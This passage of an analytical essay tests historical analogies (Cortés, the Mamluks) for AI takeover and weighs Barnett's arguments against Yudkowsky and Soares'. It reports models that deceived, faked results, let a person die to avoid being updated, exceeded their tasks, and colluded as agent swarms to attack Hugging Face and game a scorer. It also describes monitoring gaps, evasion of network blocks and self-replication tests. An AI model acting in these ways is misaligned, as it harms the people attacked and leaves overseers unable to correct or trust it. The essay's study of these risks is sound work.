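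This is a sensible rule about probabilities, since Carlsmith's chain at least includes the relevant questions, even though it relies on guesses. The rule is less helpful when a model implies that something can never happen, because an example from the Spanish conquests may then be enough to refute the model. A model also doesn't deserve much weight just because it is a model. If Thorstad is right, the mathematics of the 2021 theorem is correct but reveals little about how real AI systems will behave.

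Another commenter defended analogies that make one specific point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with vibrating strings, and a reader who objected that the two are very different would be missing the point. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a domesticated animal, because the answer depends on what the speaker is trying to show. The commenter also complained that Barnett had listed ten analogies without their original context, so readers could not tell whether the original writers had used them badly.

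Barnett replied that his main complaint was about selective objections. He recalled, while admitting his memory was unreliable, that he got much more pushback for comparing AI with domesticated animals than he would have expected for comparing it with aliens. Another reader thought he was probably right but did not find this surprising, because people have limited time and use it to criticize bad arguments for conclusions they reject. An analogy may therefore meet no objections because its conclusion is popular.

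Kokotajlo's post uses the conquests to argue a specific point, that a newcomer can gain power by recruiting allies without first becoming stronger than everyone else. People can look for evidence about that point in AI itself by asking whether anyone would help an AI system against other people, what it could offer them, and whether early helpers would attract more. The answers would be better evidence about AI than any further detail about the siege of Tenochtitlan.

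## AI is made by people and trained on their writing

People decide what an AI system learns from, test it, alter it and choose whether to release it. Montezuma had no such control over Cortés and his men. He did not choose what they learned as boys or which of them sailed, and he could not correct them when they behaved badly at his court. Someone who accepts everything Kokotajlo says about how a small force can win may still doubt that people would build an AI with any wish to fight them.

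### Barnett's picture of future AIs

In the 2024 post in which he accused others of choosing analogies selectively, Barnett also predicted that developers will create AIs within human society and shape them to do work that people want done. Because these AIs will have learned from human data, he expects them to speak human languages and share many human concepts. They will be everywhere, and hundreds of millions of people will have AI friends. People will inspect and compare AIs and keep the ones they trust. Barnett expects progress to be gradual and regulation to grow much stricter as AI affects more of life, though he thinks plenty could still go wrong.

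The Aztec case would be more like AI if the people of Tenochtitlan had raised Cortés's 500 men themselves, in their own language, and kept only those they liked. Few people would expect men raised and chosen that way to sack the city.

Customers can select only for what they notice, though, and what pleases them may not be good for them. In 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that it became a scandal. Barnett also limited his account to the period when AIs match human intelligence and begin to exceed it slightly. The people he disagrees with most are worried about what comes later.

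### How gradient descent differs from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They expect training to leave an AI with strange motives that its makers did not choose. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which in effect trained humans to have descendants but produced a species that uses birth control.

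In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that the comparison between evolution and AI training fails because the two work on different things. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They open the essay by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares have built their careers on warning of the danger. The argument about training has to be judged separately from either side's motives.

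A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, contains a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, which together determine what output it gives for any input. Gradient descent is the usual method of setting them. The program measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, calculates for each parameter whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

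new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

A toy network has one parameter, which it multiplies by its input. Its training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. If the parameter starts at 1, the network answers 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16, so increasing the parameter reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 2.6 and the answer to 5.2. A second step moves the parameter to 2.92 and the answer to 5.84. Further steps bring the parameter closer to 3, though nobody wrote that number into the program.

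Developers train a language model by adjusting billions or trillions of parameters at once to reduce its error. At first, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. Later, developers adjust the same parameters to make the model more likely to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly.

Evolution has no such access to a brain. Genes that help their carriers have children become more common, and they affect behaviour only by influencing how a brain grows and learns. Nothing a person learns goes back into their genes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the letters of DNA, while Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, or about 135 for every base.

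Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to someone who trains a program that then trains a network. The network's quirks would be hard to predict from the first program's objective, but that is little evidence about a network that people train directly. Like Barnett in 2024, they prefer to compare training with a person's learning during life, since both change the connections that produce behaviour. They give the example of a person raised in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral, who will almost certainly come to share that view.

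That example is about opinions, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about conduct. Medieval Christians learned that charging interest was a sin, but Italian bankers raised on this teaching charged it anyway and disguised it as profit on currency exchange. S.K., who published a copy of the essay with replies to each part, makes a similar point about extramarital sex, which people in many societies have condemned but still engaged in.

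One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers reach all those parameters only through a simple measure of error and a standard rule for updating, both of which would easily fit into a genome. In principle developers could control each parameter, but nobody knows what most of Llama's 405 billion parameters do, whereas anyone can see what the single number in the toy network is for. This is a good objection to the claim that access to every parameter amounts to fine control. However, the reader leaves out the data, which developers choose. Evolution had no way to give early humans a body of writing to learn from.

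### The same difference, read the other way

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent adjusts every parameter while evolution works through a small genome, but they draw the opposite conclusion from this difference. In the book's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that early humans needed to look like good friends to others, and that the simplest way for evolution to achieve this was to make them good friends, because a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. A network with billions of parameters can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly in each kind of conversation without acquiring the motive that makes people friendly.

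This reply is ingenious, but it depends on a story about how friendship evolved, and they admit on the same page that biologists have no complete theory of that. They also concede that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions. So the question is whether real goodwill is a simpler way to produce friendly text than many separate habits, and nobody has a measurement that would settle it.

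If evolution and AI training differ as much as they concede, human birth control shows only that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests replacing natural selection with the work of animal breeders, who have a result in mind, as developers do. Breeders have produced many reliably gentle dogs, but like developers, they can select only among the behaviours they see.

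### Friendly behaviour and friendly motives

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may end up liking red barns, but it may instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI was smarter or had other options.

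Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with an online poll that offered people the chance to pay a dollar so that a million children would each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. A person has 46 chromosomes, so this is the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents declined. They say not to take the poll too seriously, since most respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

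A chatbot's assurance that it means well is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it gave such assurances. Friendly and unfriendly systems would both give them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make every kind act suspect. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without evidence.

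The comparison with a colleague who brings cookies is weaker than it looks. People know from long experience that such colleagues are nearly always harmless, and the colleague was not trained to bring cookies through thousands of corrections. People have no such experience with AIs much more capable than themselves. Still, Barnett and his co-authors are right to ask what observation would count as evidence of friendliness, since a theory that discounts all good behaviour cannot be proved wrong.

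Yudkowsky and Soares say to look at how AIs behave in strange or high-pressure situations. That test is fair only if good results count as well as bad ones. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith complains that people who share his worry about misaligned AI treat each alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat the scarcity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy.

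Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-motivated AI misbehaves in one unusual test in a thousand and a badly motivated AI misbehaves in one in ten. Passing a single test hardly distinguishes them, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Passing fifty independent tests favours the well-motivated AI by about 185 to 1. This holds only if the badly motivated AI can't recognize a test. If it can, and behaves well whenever it does, passing all fifty is no better evidence of good motives than the AI's own assurances.

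Carlsmith also gives a reason to think that human writing might shape an AI's motives as well as its manners. To predict text, a language model has to learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, so it already has them when developers later train it to be honest and helpful. Evolution could not instill a desire for reproductive success this way, because nobody had that concept until recently. The reply on the book's website is that a model can predict what people say without becoming like them, just as a person can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

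In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed computer code, and the models also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a minor positive sign, since good conduct might spread across areas as bad conduct did. They doubt that the models' idea of goodness would hold up if pursued to extremes, or that having the idea means the models are motivated by it. The experiment also counts against easy confidence in training, because the researchers trained only for bad code and got other bad behavior too. But the side effects followed a recognizably human idea of a bad character, which is some evidence for Carlsmith's view.

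Carlsmith thinks the motives of current AIs may well be strange. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares because he thinks a safe AI need not share people's hopes for the distant future. It needs to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, and an AI with odd motives might do both reliably enough, just as image-recognition programs can be reliable enough to use even though they process pictures rather differently from people. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

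### The Mamluks

The Mamluks of Egypt are a closer historical match than Cortés for a force made by its own victims. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought large numbers of enslaved boys and young men, most of them Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. His household raised them as Muslims, trained them as cavalry and then freed them. He bought them because they had no family in Egypt and would owe him their careers.

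Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was advancing on Cairo. His Mamluks played a leading part in defeating it. His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, gave posts to his own followers and threatened his father's men, who killed him in May 1250. Within a few years Mamluk commanders held the sultanate openly, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest in 1517.

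So people can select, raise and train the force that overthrows them. These soldiers seem to have been loyal to al-Salih, who bought them, and they turned on his heir. If the training worked, it made them loyal to al-Salih and to one another, but he had needed them to be loyal to his dynasty. An AI could likewise be faithful to a company's instructions, or to the wording of a task, without being faithful to the public.

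Barnett could answer that the sultan's control was much cruder than a developer's. The boys had lived for years and had ordinary human ambitions before anyone in Egypt taught them anything, whereas a neural network starts as random numbers. No trainer could directly adjust a Mamluk's brain. This difference is real, and it is the same argument as the one about gradient descent, applied to a Mamluk's upbringing instead of the genome.

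The Mamluks could also be a cherry-picked example, chosen because they seized power. Muslim rulers relied on slave soldiers for about a thousand years, presumably because the soldiers usually obeyed. In the Ottoman Empire, the Janissaries, infantry originally recruited as boys from Christian families, deposed several sultans and killed Osman II in 1622, but the Ottoman family kept the throne until 1922.

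### Knowing the makers

The Mamluks already lived beside the palace, an advantage Cortés lacked. An AI trained on human writing has a similar advantage, because that writing covers its makers' laws and habits and includes much of their published work on testing and restraining AI. Barnett's picture also depends on AI learning from human writing. An AI may learn human concepts from that writing, but it also learns about human weaknesses, and developers cannot easily provide one kind of knowledge without the other.

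AI developers can do things with their systems that Montezuma could not do with the Spaniards. They can test a system in thousands of staged situations, copy it, compare versions and change it. They cannot yet determine its motives by examining its parameters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has much insight into what goes on inside a modern AI. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He notes that researchers often find ideas inside these systems that people can recognize, but adds that researchers are more likely to report the ideas they recognize.

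Being able to change an AI matters most if there is time to do it repeatedly. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars and aeroplanes became safer because engineers built successive versions and fixed what went wrong. They say language models improved in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, becoming far more obedient as OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence allows only one try, because once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, it could kill everyone, so any method of making it safe must already work by then.

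Barnett and his co-authors doubt that there is a sharp line between AIs that people can switch off like a tool and AIs that can take over the world. They write that Microsoft is too powerful for the first and much too weak for the second, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can still learn from mistakes. However, a problem could stay hidden through that range. S.K. notes that no existing AI could survive without people or defeat them, so even one with hostile aims would gain nothing by acting on them now. Both sides would therefore expect to see no takeover attempts at this stage.

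That reply assumes an AI patient enough to wait. The systems people have caught misbehaving so far were not patient, which is evidence against a concealed plan and for Barnett's expectation that trouble will show up early. Later systems could still be more careful.

### The misbehaviour of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of AI misbehaviour in the supplement *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malicious software. In Anthropic's hypothetical scenario, nine out of ten models chose, or acted out choosing, to let a person die to avoid being updated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked its results on hard programming tasks. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT flattered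 users, and chatbots encouraged people's delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

To some people, cases of AI blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism look like the work of strange, alien drives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people do all of these things, so the cases suggest that AIs have picked up human drives. They add that such behaviour is rare.

Even if AIs take after the people who made them and wrote their training data, that may be a poor defence of AI. The analogy with Cortés fails only if AIs lack motives like his, and Cortés was human. He wanted gold, and he lied to his king and his hosts. If AIs absorb human drives along with human writing, they resemble him more closely than an alien would. S.K. similarly argues that AIs with human drives might be no easier to keep harmless than the Germans were in the 1930s. Another reader of the essay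 said that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, simply because that person would want things other people don't.

Whether a motive is human or alien also matters less here than whether anyone intended it, and neither side thinks xAI meant to make Grok a Nazi. According to S.K., an employee had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. If that one clumsy sentence made Grok act like a Nazi, its makers had weak control over it, although they could also remove the sentence.

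The list doesn't show how common these faults are. The Claude Opus 4 results come from tests of an early version, and the killing happened in an invented scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude appears so often because Anthropic is the only company that builds such tests, so the list can't be used to rank the companies' products. Anthropic reported that extreme acts were rare and hard to provoke in the finished Opus 4, though more common than in earlier models.

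None of the cases involved an AI building up power over a long period for its own purposes. Carlsmith thinks the systems mostly misbehaved in pursuit of goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task, playing a role or staying in operation. The last of these is uncomfortable because it is the kind of goal that instrumental convergence predicts.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 two leading companies published judgements on new models they had trained by broadly similar methods, and reached different conclusions.

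Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic had rated it "very low" until that summer, but three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating to "low", explaining that it was less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

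In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model got the best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than recent models to overstep the limits it had been given or to take actions that are hard to undo. The company adds that its testing still has limitations. In one set of tests, run without the company's usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

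These scores are evidence that developers can train an AI to behave as they intend in the situations they think to test. The risk rating, by contrast, combines judgements about motives, ability and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that a severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, models might recognize tests more often than the company believes, or change suddenly as developers make them larger. A model with some wrong motives but little chance to act on them could receive a low rating on these grounds, and such a rating gives no assurance about a superintelligence.

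Anthropic was also judging its own product. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, did a limited review of the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as fairly lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but they say it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. An earlier critic, in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argued that Anthropic's reassurance about a previous model went further in places than its evidence, but stressed that this didn't show the model was unsafe.

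OpenAI's result was worse. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

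Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized action. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still had to investigate what had caused the decline.

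Here, training did not produce the behaviour the model's makers wanted. This also weakens the claim that each generation of models becomes easier to control, as does a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. The UK's AI Security Institute put that model through simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it completed an attack nobody had asked for, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none, though in a smaller set of tests.

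In some runs GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that no one had explicitly forbidden it. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted something like this when they wrote that knowing what people want doesn't make an AI do it. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, that no real system was harmed, and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

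GPT-6.1 Astra overreached while carrying out its users' tasks. Nothing in the reports suggests that it wanted power for itself, and this kind of overreach is far less serious than conquest. The decision to withhold it is also close to what Barnett described, with people inspecting an AI, disliking what they found and declining to release it. But selection before release doesn't protect anyone from what an AI does during training and testing. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 20 September, an OpenAI model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around a block on internet access during training. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

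OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further by rewarding the behaviour it wants, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu would call that the ordinary way to make a technology safe. If the retrained model stays within its limits, it may have learned to respect them, or it may have learned to recognize OpenAI's tests. To find out which, the company will need tests that the model cannot recognize, and these become harder to devise as models improve.

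## Conquerors had a home country and AI does not

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque fought an ocean away from home, but Spain and Portugal built their ships, supplied recruits, and gave them a place to return to and a king in whose name they could claim to act. The Spaniards also benefited from the long separation between Europe and the Americas. Smallpox had been common in Europe for centuries, so many of them had survived it as children, whereas nobody in Mexico had ever been exposed to it.

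No population of AIs developed apart from humanity, and AI systems run on computers, electricity and networks that people operate. If the conquerors won because of what they got from their home countries, their victories are little evidence of what AI could do without one.

Niko_Movich, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a version of this objection to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares the contest between AI and humanity to "guns against sticks". Movich argues that colonizers were competing for land and scarce resources, which AI does not need, and that an AI produces nothing until a person prompts it. Movich still thinks AI is dangerous, but compares the danger to that of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people bred by using a powerful tool carelessly. Those bacteria have no home country either, and they kill more than a million people a year, so a threat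 that grows up inside a society can do enormous harm. But a conqueror also has to end up in charge, and that might require a home society.

### How much help came from home

Kokotajlo argued that the conquerors more or less did without support from home, because Spain and Portugal committed only a small part of their strength. By his own figures, though, the Spaniards sent to arrest Cortés outnumbered Cortés's Spanish troops two to one, and after Cortés beat them, they made up as much as two-thirds of his Spanish force. The governor of Cuba had sent them to stop Cortés, but Cortés still benefited from his home society, because he gained soldiers and weapons that nobody in Mexico could have replaced.

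Peru is better evidence for Kokotajlo, because the Spaniards kept Cuzco with the help of Andean allies even though Manco Inca had destroyed their reinforcements. Local allies also saved Cortés, whose men found food and safe shelter in Tlaxcala after fleeing Tenochtitlan. Narváez had no such allies in Florida, and hunger helped destroy his expedition.

A conqueror can manage without much help from his home country if he finds a refuge and a source of replacements elsewhere. Whether an AI could find them depends on who controls the things it needs.

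### What an AI has instead

An AI would not need ships, because the internet can carry a copy of it almost anywhere, but the copy can do nothing without a computer powerful enough to run it. The most capable models run on specialized chips, mostly in data centres whose owners can cut the power. An AI that had broken its limits also could not expect its developer to protect it, since the developer would probably be the first to want it switched off. Cortés was in similar trouble with the governor of Cuba, but because he was in Mexico, the governor had to send an army to capture him.

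People also control the supply of recruits. A developer can start thousands of copies of a model at once, but only if it has enough free computers to run them. To run more copies than its developer allowed, an AI would have to buy computing time or take over someone else's machines.

Cortés and Pizarro could claim to speak for a king, but an AI represents no state and cannot open a bank account in its own name, so it lacks the legal standing needed to buy things. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on skills they would need to spread by themselves. The models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers. AISI concluded that the models would have serious difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human helpers. However, many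 people already let AI agents use their accounts, and an agent that misused this access would be acting with its owner's authority.

Immunity to disease would help an AI less than it helped the Spaniards. The smallpox epidemic of 1520 weakened the Aztecs while Cortés's men lived on food that his surviving allies grew. An AI needs people to run power stations and chip factories and to make repairs. An epidemic that killed a quarter of the population would kill roughly a quarter of these workers, and many of the others might stop coming to work.

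The remaining issue is loyalty. The conquistadors sometimes fought one another, but they shared a language, a religion and the knowledge that they might all die if they were defeated. AI agents share no country, but copies of one model have the same training, and Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well. In July 2026 OpenAI unintentionally tested whether they do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation that launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company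 that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Barnett had criticized Cotra's comparison of AI to a baby chimpanzee. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

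They thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was useless for this purpose, because the scorer did not work as the agents supposed. The agents wanted a good mark on a test that people had set them, not land or gold, which supports Movich's claim that an AI's goals start with people.

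AI's lack of a home country does not support the stronger claim that an AI has no goals but ours. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on another company. Some agents also stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering information and access that might be useful to the group, so they sought resources even though they had no use for territory.

### A society, a crowd or an expedition

The agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", but those words are weak evidence of what they were. Unlike a crowd, which forms because people happen to be in the same place and breaks up when they go, a society has roles and rules and replaces members who leave.

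The agents were better organized than a crowd. They divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. They developed conventions for pausing, vetoing or claiming responsibility for an action. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading others near the end of their runs to try experiments that could ruin their own results but would teach the group something. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

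In other ways the agents behaved like a crowd. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in, although they had recognized it as unethical and outside their task. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and ran it after another agent told it to. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One internal research model drove most of the attack, so copies of the same model were probably on both sides of these disputes.

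Shared training seems to have replaced some of what a shared country provides. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI believes their habit of contacting one another grew out of training that taught agents to work in authorized teams. It also found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. In early July, OpenAI accidentally wiped an earlier message board while repairing the system that held it. Agents set up another by 8 July, and did not need to remember the old one because the copies had all acquired the same habit.

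But the group could not sustain itself. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer. Even the group's recruits had come from OpenAI, which launched more agents for the evaluation on 10 and 11 July. Many of these agents found the board and joined.

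The agents were therefore something between a crowd and a society, and the closest comparison is an expedition. Cortés's company also had a rough chain of command, quarrels, and recruits who had come to Mexico for a different purpose. It could draw on Spain's Caribbean colonies, much as the agents could draw on OpenAI, which was paying for their computers without knowing how the agents were using them.

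### How people stopped the agents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after one of its own security alerts, and disclosed its part on 21 July. Between 13 and 19 July, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The account of this stage comes only from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues looked only at events up to 13 July.

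OpenAI ended the evaluation runs and quarantined the model. It did not report that any agent had copied its model to computers elsewhere, and without such copies the agents could not continue once the company stopped running them. The objection holds in this respect, since the agents depended on their opponent's computers.

The opponent has to notice first, however. Eleven days passed between the first message on the rebuilt board and the alert, and an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the earlier board in late May. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had not applied such monitoring to these evaluations. OpenAI tested the system afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so the result probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked. The agents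 also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, which it found can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same evaluation.

AISI had a similar incident later that month and dealt with it faster. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. These agents had not been copying themselves, and people again controlled the machines they ran on.

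These successes may not last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent this. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI wrote to the British prime minister in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

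### Self-replication inside and outside the laboratory

To survive its developer's response, an AI would need to copy itself onto computers the developer does not control and keep the copies running there, which researchers call self-replication. This would give the AI a refuge and replacements, both of which Cortés found in Mexico.

AISI uses 20 tests to measure the skills involved, which include obtaining a model's weights (the parameters that make up the model), obtaining computing power, installing the model and keeping it in place. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new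 computers and stay there.

The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, for example, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, though it could try again.

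AISI had listed no newer self-replication test on its blog by late November 2026, so its scores describe models more than a year old. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, has gone further in more recent laboratory tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) describes a model that broke into a computer and installed a working copy of itself, which then did the same to another computer. Palisade believes this is the first such demonstration. It points out that people would have to disable every copy to contain such an agent.

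In October Anthropic announced tests of whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Some larger models completed it, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic said that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. It expected them to spread slowly but to be hard to shut down, because there would be no central switch.

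Outside experts were divided. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the chance of an AI spreading this way was not zero, but nobody yet knew how high it was. Sceptics had also argued that AI models are too large to move easily and would struggle to find enough computing power to run on their own.

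The sceptics' argument still has some force, because the most capable models are the hardest to hide. A small model might survive on thousands of television boxes, but it would be much less capable than the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic suggested that small models might find ways to reach data-centre chips, but the owners of those expensive machines watch them, though perhaps not closely enough. Small models also keep improving, so the difficulty of hiding large ones will offer less protection.

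An AI might find it easier to rely on people than to produce what it needs itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models and the developers can't switch them off. A company, criminal group or government could shelter such a model and give it electricity, chips and legal cover. The Tlaxcalans supported Cortés in a similar way, and they too expected to gain from it.

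### A force inside its opponent's infrastructure

A force that already lives among its opponents may not need a base anywhere else. The Mamluks had no home country supporting them when they took power in Egypt. They ruled using Egypt's taxes and fortresses, and they bought more boys from the Black Sea region to replenish their ranks. The Spaniards in Mexico likewise relied on Indigenous farmers for food before and after the conquest. Conquerors usually live off the country they conquer, so an AI's dependence on human infrastructure does not by itself prevent a takeover.

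If the two sides fell out, the result would depend on which could hold out longer. Egyptian farmers could not stop the harvest to spite the Mamluks without starving themselves. At present the owner of a data centre could disconnect an AI and lose little except money. This would change if hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on the same AI systems, because people would then hurt themselves by switching the systems off. They might hesitate, or argue for days about whether it was necessary.

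An AI also has needs that the Mamluks did not. Its chips wear out, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. If it killed everyone, it would stop working when its hardware or electricity failed, unless it already had machines that could do all the work. Until such machines exist, an AI would have to keep many people working for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Its dependence on people therefore protects them better against extermination than against domination. Under Spanish rule, for example, the Aztecs' descendants went on farming and paying tribute.

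### Whether AI has a lineage of its own

The conquerors' homelands also had a separate history, during which Eurasia developed things the Aztecs had never seen. AI's short history has taken place entirely among people, and language models learn mostly from human writing.

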